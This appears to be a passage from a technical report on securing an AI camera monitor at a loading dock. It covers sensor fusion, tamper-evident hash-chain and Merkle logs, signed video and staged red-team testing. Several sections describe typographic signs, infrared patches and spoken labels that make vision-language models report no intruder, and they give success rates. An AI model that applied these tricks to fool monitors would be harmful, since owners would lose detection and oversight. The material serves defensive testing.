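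The miss rate depends heavily on whether the software detects that a channel is silent. Under two-of-three voting, a silent channel that the software counts as "no" raises the miss rate from 2.8 to 19 percent. If the software recognizes the fault and accepts a report from either remaining channel, the miss rate falls to 1 percent, but this causes about six false alarms a night until someone repairs the sensor. In the freight-train design, a channel that detects a fault reports it, and the voting software signals that obstacle detection has failed. The dock's equivalent is to alert the guard and, if the fault persists, post someone at the door.

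Switching to the remaining sensors works only if each can recognize an entry by itself. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes independent sensing channels from sensors that a vehicle must combine to build one picture of the road. If one of the combined sensors fails, the vehicle may be unable to interpret its surroundings. Similarly, radar that only supplies distances to the dock's VLM would not be a backup for the VLM.

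When a sign tricks the VLM into answering "no", only a channel that the sign doesn't affect can reveal the error. A health check won't catch it, because the camera works, the frames are new, and the VLM promptly returns a correctly formatted answer.

### Combined sensors in the field

The most detailed field results come from Sandia National Laboratories, which developed software called Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) with the company Management Sciences. DMA combines detections from radar, video and other sensors, and looks for movement that resembles a person heading somewhere rather than rain or swaying plants. It sometimes requires sensors to agree and sometimes accepts one sensor's report. *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) gives results from four sites.

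| Site | Period | Nuisance alarms from the sensors | Nuisance alarms after DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter | 6 months | Over 150,000 | 1 |
| Desert, outside the fence | 28 hours | Over 150,000 | 0 |
| Cook nuclear plant, lakeside | 61 hours | Thousands | None from weather or waves, too many from wildlife |
| Waterford nuclear plant | 15 days | Thousands | None from rain, under 1 a day from birds |

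The system also exceeded the US Department of Energy's detection requirements for people who walked, ran or crawled, with two exceptions. At the Cook plant it needed a faster sensor to detect runners, and at Waterford the result applied only where the radar had a clear line of sight.

Combining sensors can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas the simple voting rules reduce one but increase the other. DMA can use the path of a movement as extra evidence. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026), a presentation on small nuclear reactors, describes 95 drone flights used to test three radars, each alone and combined with a passive radio sensor. With the first radar, adding the sensor raised the detection rate from 23 to 42 percent and cut daily nuisance alarms from 60 to 2. With the second, detection rose from 54 to 67 percent and alarms fell from 509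 to 4; with the third, detection rose from 80 to 88 percent and alarms fell from 33 to 2. Even the best combination missed about one drone in eight.

On the ground, the same presentation reports 35 detections in 35 attempts for each of four kinds of movement. For each kind, that result supports a detection rate of at least 92 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so the miss rate could still be several percent.

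No one is reported to have used a printed sign or an adversarial patch in these tests. After discussing the results in 2024, the NRC asked for an assessment of weaknesses that the tests might not have revealed. Under the 2025 plan, several agencies would try to pass through the detection zone unnoticed, and Sandia would determine whether a sensor or DMA was responsible for each success. In April 2026, Sandia expected to complete the assessment that June. Until such results are public, the field data provide strong evidence that the system limits nuisance alarms but only weak evidence that it resists deception.

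### Attacks on more than one kind of sensor

Adding a thermal camera doesn't guarantee independence, because one object can disguise both its appearance and its heat. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a patch whose colors also change how it looks in infrared. Such effects depend on conditions like sunlight and wind, so they may be weak inside a warehouse at night. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, used materials instead. The heat radiation from a surface is

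*j* = *εσT*⁴

where *T* is its absolute temperature, *σ* is a constant and *ε* is the material's emissivity, which measures how readily it radiates. Polished aluminum with an emissivity of 0.15 gives off one sixth as much radiation as a ceramic with 0.90 at the same temperature. The ratio stays the same as both warm up or cool down, so the patch keeps its thermal pattern in different weather. The same principle could make lettering visible to a thermal camera.

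In simulation, the patches caused detectors to fail on 64 to 86 percent of targets, compared with 2 to 17 percent for random patches. A patch made for one detector still worked on another in 36 to 63 percent of cases. Against YOLOv5, one of the detectors, the reported success rates were 64 percent on visible images and 77 percent on infrared ones. If these rates describe the same targets, an operator who accepted a detection from either image would still miss between 41 and 64 percent of them, depending on how much the failures overlap.

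The rates overstate how practical these attacks are at the dock. Huang and colleagues designed the patches mainly for vehicles, let them cover up to 30 percent of the box around the target, and never built a physical one. Their calculation also assumes that a surface gives off more heat than it reflects. Even so, a visible-light camera and a thermal camera watching the same spot are less independent than a camera and a door contact.

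Microphones create a different problem if they feed a model that understands speech. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added false spoken or written labels to videos and asked models what the videos showed. The table gives the share of answers that matched the false label.

| Model | Speech | Text | Both with the same label |
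|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24% | 50% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Speech and text in the picture reinforced each other against the Qwen model, succeeding together more often than the roughly 62 percent expected if they had worked independently. The Gemini models resisted this combination much better, but not on a harder multiple-choice test, where speech that stated a wrong option raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of choosing it from 10 to 43 percent.

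People nearby may not notice such speech. In a listening study with 16 participants, very quiet speech went unnoticed in 77 percent of ratings, yet it increased how often the Qwen model gave the attacker's intended wrong answer from 18 to 22 percent. Louder speech worked better but was easier to hear. In a test closer to monitoring, the model flagged 26 percent of harmful videos, but only 8 percent when a voice said the video was safe.

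Chen and Ghadiyaram mixed the speech into the video files, so speech played through a loudspeaker at a noisy dock might work less often. Defenses helped only a little. On the multiple-choice test, extra training on attacked videos lowered the attack's success rate against the Qwen model from 61 to 52 percent, while a warning in the prompt lowered it only to 59 percent.

PandaGPT, another model in the study, was almost immune, apparently because it barely understands speech. Connecting the dock's microphone to a separate detector that recognizes only sounds such as breaking glass or a moving door can provide the same protection. An intruder could still drown out those sounds or stay quiet, but could not use spoken instructions to make the detector report an empty dock.

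## How is a tamper-evident log built, and what does it prove?

A mismatch between the door contact's record and the camera model's is useful evidence only if both records survive unaltered. Someone with access to the loading dock's database could delete the door opening at 2:14 a.m., and every remaining record would then indicate that nobody came in that night. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect the deletion afterwards, though it can't prevent it. The method needs only a few quick calculations and someone outside the company to keep a copy of the result.

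### Chaining the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value, the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a night of video. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash, called a collision.

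The log software computes a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ)

*H* is the hash function, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. Each hash depends on every entry so far. Suppose an attacker changes the answer for 2:14 a.m. from "yes" to "no". The table uses invented four-character hashes to keep the example short.

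| Entry | Person came in? | Original hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:12 a.m. | No | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2:14 a.m. | Yes, changed to no | 40a9 | d35b |
| 2:16 a.m. | No | e862 | 19f0 |
| 2:18 a.m. | No | 0b77 | a4c6 |

If the attacker changes only the answer, anyone who recomputes the 2:14 hash gets d35b but finds 40a9 in the log. If the attacker replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to 2:16. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proved that two different sequences of entries can end in the same hash only if someone has found a collision.

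### Why the log needs an anchor

An attacker who can run the log software can also recompute all the later hashes, and so can the operator, who may have a motive after a theft. The altered chain is then consistent from start to finish. The only sign of the change is that the chain ends in a4c6 instead of 0b77, which can be detected only if someone kept a copy of the original final hash.

An anchor is a copy of the log's current hash held by someone the log's operator does not control. The dock's software could send its latest 32-byte hash to the company's insurer every hour without revealing anything about the dock. If an investigator later recomputes the chain up to 3 a.m. and the result differs from the insurer's copy for that hour, someone has changed an entry from before 3 a.m.

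If an attacker alters the 2:14 entry at 2:30 and recomputes the chain, the false version will be anchored at 3:00. The software could leave less time for such changes by sending an extra anchor after every alert or door opening.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several kinds of anchor for logs of AI agents' actions. The paper treats write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits. If the parties to a possible dispute can agree in advance on whom to trust, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be the cheapest option. A public blockchain makes sense if they can't agree. The paper estimates that anchoring to a blockchain once every 100 entries costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or 0.23 cents per anchor. At that price, hourly anchors for the dock would cost about $20 a year, though blockchain fees vary. The dock's owner and insurer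 can probably agree on a third party to trust, in which case they don't need a blockchain.

An anchor helps detect tampering only if someone compares it with the log. Crosby and Wallach argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that part of a log is not tamper-evident if the operator knows nobody will check it.

### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect entries that the machine has written but not yet sent elsewhere. The logging machine shares a secret key, *A*₁, with a trusted computer. For entry number *i*, the machine does the following:

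1. It computes the chain hash *h*ᵢ.
2. It uses the key *A*ᵢ to compute an authentication code for *h*ᵢ, which nobody can produce without that key.
3. It computes the next key, *A*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ᵢ).
4. It permanently erases *A*ᵢ.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 400 finds only the key *A*₄₀₁. Recovering *A*₄₀₀ would require reversing the hash function, so the intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted computer can derive every key from *A*₁ and will detect the missing entries when it next receives the log.

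The method does not protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder can compute all the later keys. If someone takes over the dock's server at 2:20 a.m., the 2:14 entry is safe from undetected changes, but anything from 2:20 onward may be false. The method also assumes that the machine erases its old keys. A dishonest operator could save a copy of *A*₁ on the first day and later rewrite everything, so a log with evolving keys still needs an anchor.

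Schneier and Kelsey also have the machine write a closing entry and erase its last key when it shuts down properly. An intruder can't cut off the end of the log and forge an earlier closing entry. If the closing entry is missing, the machine either stopped unexpectedly or lost part of its log.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check one entry in a hash chain against a later anchor, an auditor needs every entry or hash in between. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. Here is a tree for seven of the dock's clips:

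```
                         root
                    /            \
              h1-4                  h5-7
            /      \              /      \
        h1-2        h3-4      h5-6        h7
       /    \      /    \    /    \        |
      h1    h2    h3    h4  h5    h6       |
      |     |     |     |   |     |        |
     2:08  2:10  2:12  2:14 2:16  2:18    2:20
```

The software hashes each entry to get h1 to h7. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h1-2, and continues upward until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so the operator only has to anchor the root.

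An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to a tree with a given root. For the 2:14 entry, the proof consists of h3, h1-2 and h5-7. The auditor hashes the entry to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h3-4, combines that with h1-2 to get h1-4, and combines that with h5-7 to get a root. If this root matches the anchored one, the entry is part of the log. The auditor doesn't need to receive the other six entries, which may show people unconnected to the dispute.

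A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the insurer received h1-4 as the root when the log had four entries. To check the root for seven entries, the insurer needs only h5-7, because hashing h1-4 and h5-7 together should give the new root. If the operator has changed any of the first four entries, no proof will pass this check.

An inclusion proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with a million entries has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In *RFC 9162*, which specifies a public logging system for website certificates, a consistency proof has at most one more hash. The dock's captions alone would take almost four years to reach a million entries.

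### Witnesses and split views

A dishonest operator might keep two versions of the log and show one to the insurer and the other to the police. Each version could be consistent by itself. The insurer and the police can catch this by comparing roots, but they may never talk to each other.

A witness can do the comparison for them. Mih (2026), in a draft internet standard for logs kept on an operator's own equipment, defines a witness as a party other than the operator. The witness receives checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's size and root, and verifies that each is consistent with those before it. It then keeps the checkpoint or adds its own signature. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these added signatures, lets a reader require signatures from several witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

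If a log has *N* witnesses and readers require *q* signatures, any two sets of *q* witnesses share at least 2*q* − *N* members. With five witnesses and four required signatures, a split view would therefore need at least three dishonest or compromised witnesses to sign both versions of the log. One warehouse hardly needs five witnesses of its own, but a security company could use the same group for thousands of sites.

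### Speed and size in practice

Crosby and Wallach tested their version of a Merkle tree, the history tree, on a log of 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event was about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. One processor core of that era could log 1,750 events a second, and 83 percent of its work was signing a new checkpoint after each event. They estimated that it could log 10,500 events a second if the signing were done elsewhere.

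*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) describes a Merkle log designed for small connected devices. On a workstation with 32 GB of memory, the log processed more than 130,000 entries a second with a peak memory use below 5 MB, but it doesn't sign entries. The team left tests on devices such as the Raspberry Pi to future work. A camera or small recorder would be slower, but these results don't show by how much.

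The size of a proof depends on how software stores it as well as on how many hashes it contains. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof needs 14 hashes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that stores each hash in 32 bytes, so the proof takes 448 bytes. Yağız and colleagues' proofs average 1,006 bytes because their format uses 64 to 79 bytes per hash. Both sizes are much smaller than a video clip.

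Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. At that size, a year of the dock's captions would need about 135 MB of extra storage. The prototype detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split view in the team's tests, and Yağız and colleagues also detected every altered entry. These results follow from the mathematics, so the tests mainly check whether the code is correct. That is still worth checking, because an earlier version of Yağız and colleagues' evaluation counted each altered entry twice and reported accuracies above 100 percent.

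### What the dock should record

The log has to let an investigator reconstruct what the system received, what it returned and what people did about it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record similar details for AI agents, including the proposed action, the rules that applied, any human approval and the software version. For the dock, each clip could have an entry like this:

| Field | What it contains | What it lets an investigator check |
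|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | The clip's number, start and end | Whether an entry is missing |
| Video | A hash of the stored clip | Whether the footage is the original |
| Frames | Hashes and times of the 16 frames, as the VLM received them | What the model could have detected |
| Sensor readings | Door contact, other detectors and their condition | Whether another channel disagreed |
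| Prompt | The operator's exact wording | Whether someone changed the question |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Which model to use when repeating the test |
| Raw output | The full answer before any processing | Whether the software misread the answer |
| Alert decision | The rule's version and its result | Why the guard did or did not get an alert |

The software should write an entry for every clip, including those with the answer "no", because a missed intruder will be among them. The guard's response comes later and needs its own entry, with the guard's identity, the time, the action and the clip number, because adding it to the original entry would change that entry's hash.

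Identical content must also produce identical bytes. If one program writes "2:14" and another writes "02:14", the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a format that fixes the order of the fields and how numbers are written.

If the VLM runs on a provider's servers, the operator can record only the version name that the provider reports. The provider could change or retire the model behind that name, which would make repeating the test unreliable. A model on the operator's own hardware is easier to document because the software can hash the model's files.

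### Signing video inside the camera

A log that starts at the server can't show what happened to the video on its way there, so the camera can sign the video before sending it. The camera uses a private key to sign a hash of the video, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the video came from that camera and hasn't changed since it was signed.

ONVIF, an industry group that sets standards for security cameras, has published a common method for signing video in its *Media Signing Add-on (Release Candidate)*. The camera regularly inserts a small signed document into the video stream. According to ONVIF's *MediaSigning Spec v2606*, this document includes the hashes of all frames since the last signing. The method covers live H.264 and H.265 video, and ONVIF plans to add audio later. ONVIF has also published open-source code for signing and checking the video.

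Axis' *Signed video*, a camera maker's guide for software developers, notes that a file may end with frames the camera had not yet signed. An investigator who exports the dock's 2:14 clip should therefore include the video up to the next signature. The signature also can't directly verify what the VLM receives, because it covers the compressed video and the VLM receives decoded, often smaller frames. The dock's server should check the signature before decoding the video, then record the hashes of the frames it sends to the VLM. An auditor can later repeat the conversion from the signed video and compare the hashes, provided the log records the exact software and settings.

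A signature alone doesn't stop a stream attacker from replaying old footage, because last night's video of the empty dock still has a valid signature tonight. The server also has to check a signed time or counter and reject anything that is not current. If someone places a screen in front of the lens, the camera will still produce a valid signature for its video of the screen.

C2PA, a coalition that maintains a standard for recording where digital media come from, began working with ONVIF in 2025. Its standard can also record edits, which could help when an operator blurs bystanders' faces before giving a clip to the police. In Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025), C2PA's Andrew Jenks described video security as a field in which "footage must reflect reality without alteration". A signature can help show that footage wasn't altered,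 but it can't show that the scene was what it appeared to be.

The private keys also need protection. If a signing key is in an ordinary file, an intruder can copy it and sign false records from anywhere. A security chip can sign without releasing the key, though an intruder who controls the server may still be able to make it sign false entries. The camera, the door contact and the log should each have their own key, so that one stolen key doesn't compromise all three. Auditors should get the public keys from a source other than the log, since an attacker who replaces the log could also replace the keys stored with it.

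### Finding gaps

Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a log built for AI decisions that checks its numbering whenever it restarts. If entry 418 directly follows entry 416, the software rejects the log.

An event that never reaches the log gets no number and leaves no gap in the sequence. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee completeness. The dock can reduce this problem by giving each sensor its own counter. If the door contact's message 819 arrives after message 817, the server can detect that message 818 was lost on the way.

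Counters don't help when a sensor stops sending entries, so each sensor also needs a regular "still running" entry. The camera model already produces one caption every two minutes, so a day with fewer than 720 captions is incomplete. The door contact may have nothing to report for hours, so it should send a signed status message every minute. If three in a row are missing, the software can alert the guard.

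Someone could also delete the end of the log and stop the software, leaving a shorter chain that is still valid. The insurer would notice if the 3 a.m. anchor failed to arrive or covered fewer entries than the one at 2 a.m. This works only if the insurer's software treats a missing anchor as a warning.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that several machines also record each other's latest hashes. If the door controller stores the camera server's hash every few minutes, and the server stores the controller's, an attacker has to alter both logs to rewrite either one.

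Sequence numbers establish the order of entries but not their times, because the machine's clock may be wrong. Anchors can narrow down the time. If the 2:14 entry is missing from the 2 a.m. root but present in the 3 a.m. root, the software added it to the log during that hour, though the event itself may have happened earlier. Hourly anchors can't distinguish 2:14 from 2:40, so the operator still needs to keep the clocks synchronized.

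### Writing the entry before confirming it

When software saves a log entry, the operating system often keeps it in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If the power fails in that moment, the entry is lost. For each entry, Beshane's log can return a signed receipt that records whether the software forced the entry to disk before issuing the receipt.

Forcing each entry to disk makes logging much slower. On an Apple M4 Pro computer with four simultaneous workers, the median time per entry rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and the rate fell from about 27,000 to about 240 entries a second. That could be too slow for a busy online service, but the dock produces only one caption every two minutes, and a guard won't notice a 16-millisecond delay.

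The dock's software should therefore write each alert, and any decision by the guard to dismiss it, to disk before confirming that a record exists. The guard's console can keep the signed receipts, so an operator who later removes an entry has to explain why a valid receipt for it exists.

Beshane's software stops accepting new records after a failed write, which makes sense when no action is allowed without a record. At the dock, however, a full disk would then stop the alarm. The software should send the alert anyway, label it as unrecorded and report the fault.

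A burglar may also steal or smash the recorder. An anchor could then show that entries existed, but nobody could reconstruct them from a 32-byte hash. The operator needs a copy of the log and the important footage at another location.

### An unchanged record can still be false

If a sign makes the VLM answer "no" while a man carries a box through the door, the software logs and anchors the false answer, and every later check of the log succeeds.

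Tamper-evident logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", as Kelsey put it in a message reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). In this case the machine records the logs honestly, and only the model is wrong. Outside witnesses would not notice the error either, because they verify that everyone receives the same log without judging whether its contents are legitimate (transparency.dev, *Can I Get a Witness Network*).

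The log still helps if the original footage exists. An investigator can hash the stored clip and compare the result with the log to confirm that it is the video the system recorded. The clip shows the man and the sign. The investigator can then give the same model the same frames and prompt, once with the sign visible and once with it masked, to test whether the sign changed the answer. The log also preserves the door contact's report for 2:14, which gives the investigator a reason to check that clip out of the day's 720.

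Without the footage, the frame hashes are nearly useless, because nobody can turn them back into pictures and they are consistent with either a correct or a false answer. An intact log could do harm if a court or an insurer took "tamper-evident" to mean "accurate". The operator should describe a logged "no" as "the model answered no at 2:14", which the log can support, rather than "nobody entered at 2:14".

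### Deleting footage without breaking the log

Tamper-evident logs can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organizations to delete personal data when they no longer need it, and sometimes when the person concerned asks. But deleting an entry from a hash chain makes the chain fail its checks.

The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full content, store it separately, and put only its hash and a few basic details in the log. The dock could do the same with footage, captions and the names of guards. After the operator deletes a clip, its hash stays in the log, so the rest of the log remains verifiable. A new entry should record what the operator deleted, when and why.

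Deleting an encryption key can make all copies of a clip unreadable at once, including backups, but each clip needs an independent random key. The keys in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design do not work for this, because the software derives each of them from a master secret and could derive a deleted key again. Their purpose is to let an auditor open three records out of a thousand without access to the others.

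A leftover hash can also reveal the original data if, as Beshane warns, there are few possible values. For example, someone can identify a number plate from its hash by hashing every possible plate until one matches. Adding a long random value to the plate before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes the random value along with the plate. Regulators may still treat the remaining hash as personal data.

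Crosby and Wallach's history tree also lets an operator prove that they deleted only what a stated rule allowed. Each branch carries labels that summarize its entries, such as whether any of them is marked "keep". If none is, the operator can delete the branch and leave its hash and labels as proof. In one test on 4 million events, this removed 98 percent of the events and 95 percent of the tree. Any audit that needs the deleted entries has to happen before they are deleted.

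How long to keep the video is a harder question, because nobody can check a caption once its footage is gone. The operator could delete each caption along with its footage, and keep clips longer when there was an alert or the sensors disagreed. This would still lose footage of events that every channel missed, so there might be nothing to examine if a theft were discovered two months later.

### What the EU AI Act requires

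The EU AI Act sets record-keeping duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. As Zhang summarizes, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, Article 14 requires human oversight that includes the ability to intervene, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets a similar six-month duty for organizations that use the systems. None of these articles requires a hash chain or an anchor, and Beshane points out that logging alone does not satisfy the human oversight requirement.

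The dock's alarm may not be high-risk, since it only detects whether a person came in. The Act's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification and systems that monitor workers' performance or behavior. If the warehouse began identifying people by their faces or evaluating employees from the captions, the duties could apply.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Guidance from before that proposal may give the wrong date, so an operator should rely on the amended text of the Act.

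### Signature schemes that the operator can replace

Signatures from cameras, logs and witnesses are only as secure as the mathematics behind them. Someone who could forge them could make a false log look approved by every party. That risk became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

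The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rely on different mathematics. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster move.

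A log's operator can't tell from this whether a particular older scheme is safe. Beshane's prototype, for instance, uses Ed25519, which is not one of the post-quantum standards. Newer schemes can have weaknesses too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The operator should therefore plan to replace whatever scheme the log uses.

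Each signature should name its algorithm and key, and a checkpoint should be able to carry several signatures. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for signed log roots, recommends the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-44 but allows others. It also requires software to ignore signatures it doesn't recognize. An operator can therefore add a new signature beside the old one, give auditors time to update and then drop the old one.

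A new signature on the current Merkle root covers every old entry, so the operator doesn't have to sign each one again. This works if the operator signs and anchors the root while the old signature scheme is still trustworthy. If the old scheme fails later, a forger still can't change an entry under a root the insurer already holds without finding a hash collision.

Hash functions can also fail. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype used SHA-1, for which researchers have since produced collisions. To replace a hash function, the software has to rehash the original entries and footage while the old hashes still identify them reliably, which it can't do for content the operator has deleted.

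Cameras are harder to update than servers and often stay in use for many years. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Signing once a second with ML-DSA-44 adds about half a percent to a video stream of 4 megabits per second, so bandwidth is a minor obstacle. Before buying a camera, the operator should ask whether a software update can change its signature scheme and whether its processor is fast enough for the new one.

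## How should a monitoring system be tested against these attacks?

A log can prove that the loading dock's VLM answered "no" at 2:14 a.m., but not that the answer was right. To measure how often the system is wrong, the owner or an auditor can stage entries at the dock and compare the alerts and records with the script for those entries.

The test needs written permission from the site's owner and consent from the people on camera. A supervisor should know the schedule so that nobody calls the police, but the guard on duty should not, because a guard who expects a test may react faster than usual.

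*AI security testing*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises testers to use the same model version, prompt and settings as in everyday operation, and to send attacks along the route that untrusted data normally take. At the dock, that means putting a printed sign in front of the installed camera instead of giving the model an edited picture.

### Four versions of the same entry

Suppose a tester comes through the door, picks up a parcel and leaves after 40 seconds. The tester repeats this 60 times in each of four versions. The results in the table are invented.

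| Version | Entries missed, of 60 | What the difference from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 3 | – |
| Blank sign | 6 | An object that covers part of the scene |
| Harmless text | 7 | Lettering, whatever it means |
| Test text | 31 | The meaning of the words |

The blank sign serves the same purpose as the gray square that Liang and colleagues placed on people before testing a patch. The harmless text could be a notice about opening hours, with the same length, letter size and colors as the test text. The last row has 28 more misses than the first, but the words' meaning accounts for only 24 of them, so comparing just those two rows would overstate the attack's effect.

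Testers should test signs that give an order separately from signs that give a false label, because a filter may stop one and not the other. They should also hang each sign at an empty dock and count the false alarms.

The four versions should run in random order, with the same person, clothes and route each time. If all the blank-sign entries took place at dusk and all the test-text entries at midnight, lighting could explain any difference in the results. Entries should be 4 minutes apart so that no two-minute clip contains two of them. At that rate, the 240 entries take 16 hours.

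### Distance, light and angle

Three distances, three angles and two light levels make 18 combinations. Running all four versions 60 times in each would take 4,320 entries, more than a warehouse is likely to allow. A pilot with five test-text entries per combination takes 90. The testers can then run the full comparison twice, once under ordinary conditions and once under the conditions where the sign did the most harm in the pilot.

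Testers should report the worst-case result separately from the average over a whole site. In their smart-glasses study, Li and colleagues first tested different viewing conditions, then used bright pictures taken within 2 meters for their main results. Those rates describe the worst case, where conditions favor the attacker, rather than a site-wide average.

For each entry, the testers should also note the letters' pixel height in the frames the VLM receives, so that the result is easier to apply to another camera. If the dock's camera switches to infrared at night, they need to test both modes.

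### Why success per image is the wrong final measure

A monitor might judge each frame separately and alert the guard if it flags any of them. With frames 8 seconds apart, the 40-second entry would appear in five. If the sign keeps the monitor from flagging 80 percent of these frames on average, the share of events missed depends on how the failures are distributed across events.

| Pattern of failures | Events missed |
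|---|---|
| The sign silences exactly four frames in every event | 0% |
| Each frame fails independently | 33% |
| All five frames fail together, or none does | 80% |

The middle figure is 0.8⁵. All three monitors would have the same per-image attack success rate, even though one catches every intruder and another misses four out of five.

Failures probably cluster when a legible poster hangs on a wall, because the poster looks much the same in every frame. They may be more scattered when the sign is on a moving person, since blur and angle change between frames. Testers can find out only by counting whole events. The dock's VLM gives one answer per clip instead of one per frame, but the same problem arises when an entry spans two clips.

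### Misses, delays and false records

Scoring by event is an old practice in video security. For the UK government's i-LIDS trials, actors staged events such as entering a fenced zone, and the organizers ran the footage through each product. According to the Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), a product had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm, and a later alarm counted as false.

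The dock's system would do badly under that rule because it can't send an alert until the two-minute clip has ended. Only an entry that began in the last 10 seconds of a clip, or one in twelve, could produce an alert in time. Each of the others would count as a missed event, and its late alert as a false alarm. A thief who needs 40 seconds will often be gone before the alert arrives. The dock's owner may accept a longer delay than the rule allows, but should set the limit before the test. The testers should report the median and the longest delay, measured from the door opening to the alert appearing on the guard's screen.

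The i-LIDS trials combined detections and false alarms into one score:

*F* = (*α* + 1)*rp* / (*r* + *αp*)

Here *r* is recall, *p* is precision, and a larger *α* gives recall more weight. The Home Office used a larger *α* for products that only triggered a recording, where false alarms matter less. With *α* = 1, a product with 95 percent recall and 50 percent precision scores 0.66, and so does one with 50 percent recall and 95 percent precision. The first misses 5 percent of burglars and the second misses 50 percent, so the dock's owner should ask for the missed-event rate and the number of false alarms a night as separate figures.

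The testers also need to compare the stored record with the script. The record is correct if an entry at the right time describes a person coming in and Monday's summary mentions the visit. The record can fail these checks even when the guard got an alert, for instance if the caption describes the intruder as a courier.

The results should show each channel's output in its own column. If the door contact detects every staged entry, the system's missed-event rate will be zero even if the sign fools the VLM half the time. An intruder who cuts through the wall would avoid the door contact and have to fool only the VLM.

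### How many entries are enough?

If the true missed-event rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent entries is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Entries, none missed | Missed-event rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
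| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A system that misses none of 60 test entries could therefore still have a true miss rate as high as about 5 percent, or one burglar in twenty. With one miss in 60, the upper limit rises to about 8 percent, and with two, to about 10 percent. Similarly, a system that raises no false alarms over ten quiet nights could still average as many as 0.3 a night.

Small samples are even less reliable for comparing two versions. Li and colleagues reported that signs fooled GPT-4o in 43 percent of photographs with the text at the top right and 21 percent with it at the bottom left. Judging from the percentages, each position had about 14 photographs, so the difference is probably 6 successes against 3. That difference has a margin of error of roughly 34 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. If a sign at the dock raised misses from 3 in 60 to 15 in 60, the difference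 would be 20 points with a margin of about 12, which would be good evidence of a real effect.

These calculations assume independent trials, and frames from one scene are not independent. They show the same person, sign and light, so if the model misreads one frame it will probably misread the next. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set of frames is worth:

*N* = *kf* / (1 + (*f* − 1)*c*)

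Ten events with 16 frames each give 160 results. If the correlation between results within one event is 0.9, these are worth about 11 independent trials, hardly more than the number of events.

Running the model again on the same clip measures how much its answer varies by chance, which is why OWASP recommends repeated runs, but it doesn't add an independent entry either. Even 60 separate entries by one person on one evening mostly reflect that person and that evening, so the testers should spread the entries over several nights and people, with every person doing all four versions.

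### Testers who know the defenses

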